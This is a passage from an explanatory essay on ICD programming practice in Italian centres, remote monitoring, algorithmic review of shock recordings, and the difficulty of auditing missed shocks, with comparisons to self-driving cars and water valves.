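Practice changed slowly despite good evidence. *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery* (Perrotta, Calò and colleagues, 2026) examined the ICD settings of 4,021 remotely monitored patients at 27 Italian centres. Before 2020, only 0.3% of the devices met all the criteria for high-rate programming, although an international expert statement had backed this approach in 2015. Boston Scientific changed its factory settings in June 2020, and by 2023 the share had risen to 15%. Doctors rarely changed the settings during follow-up, and only four more devices met the criteria at the end than at the start.

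Patients with high-rate settings had their first shock at about half the rate of other patients. But doctors chose the settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Perrotta and colleagues did not review the electrograms, so they could not tell how many of the avoided shocks would have been inappropriate.

Remote monitoring also lets doctors act on early signs of trouble. In one trial cited by Fleeman and Aleong, 5% of remotely monitored patients had an inappropriate shock over 27 months, compared with 10.4% of those who only had clinic visits. Simpson and colleagues describe software that tracks lead resistance and implausibly fast signals so that doctors can intervene before a shock. They also mention attempts to combine electrograms with other bodily measurements, though no large study has tested these combinations.

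A patient who is awake could also provide evidence. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes that patients confirm through a phone app whether they need treatment. Some people tolerate a fast rhythm well, which heart rate alone does not show. The app is still a concept, and it would have to work for someone who is frightened or about to faint.

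Software can also review the recordings. In one study, an algorithm matched a panel's consensus in 95% of cases, and groups of three electrophysiologists matched it in 94%. Without the atrial signal, the figures were 91% and 90%. Many studies still rely on people. In *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, for example, two cardiologists classified every treatment by consensus.

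### What other devices lack

An ICD's decisions are unusually easy to judge. ICDs shock so rarely that reviewers in MADIT II could examine every episode from 719 patients, while a self-driving car makes more decisions than that on a single trip. An electrogram also usually shows where a rhythm started, and specialists are trained to read it. There is no comparable recording to show how long a car should wait behind a bus, and no profession reviews the decisions of water valves.

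Even for ICDs, reviewers have thousands of recordings of shocks that the devices gave, but few of cases where they wrongly withheld one. An ICD may store nothing when it fails to detect a rhythm, and a patient who dies cannot report the failure. Researchers in SCD-HeFT had to ask relatives for permission to read the device after a death, and obtained data for only 64 of the 173 ICD patients who died. *Death with an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, a similar study from MADIT II, had device data from the time of death for only 44 patients who died of cardiac causes.

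Doctors can partly fill this gap by setting a slower rate zone to "monitor", so that the ICD records fast rhythms without treating them and reviewers can examine decisions not to act. In the Italian data, the share of ICDs with their lowest zone set this way rose from 18% before 2020 to 88% in 2023. The maker of a household water valve could similarly have it store the flow readings whenever the estimated probability of a leak nears the level for closing without reaching it.
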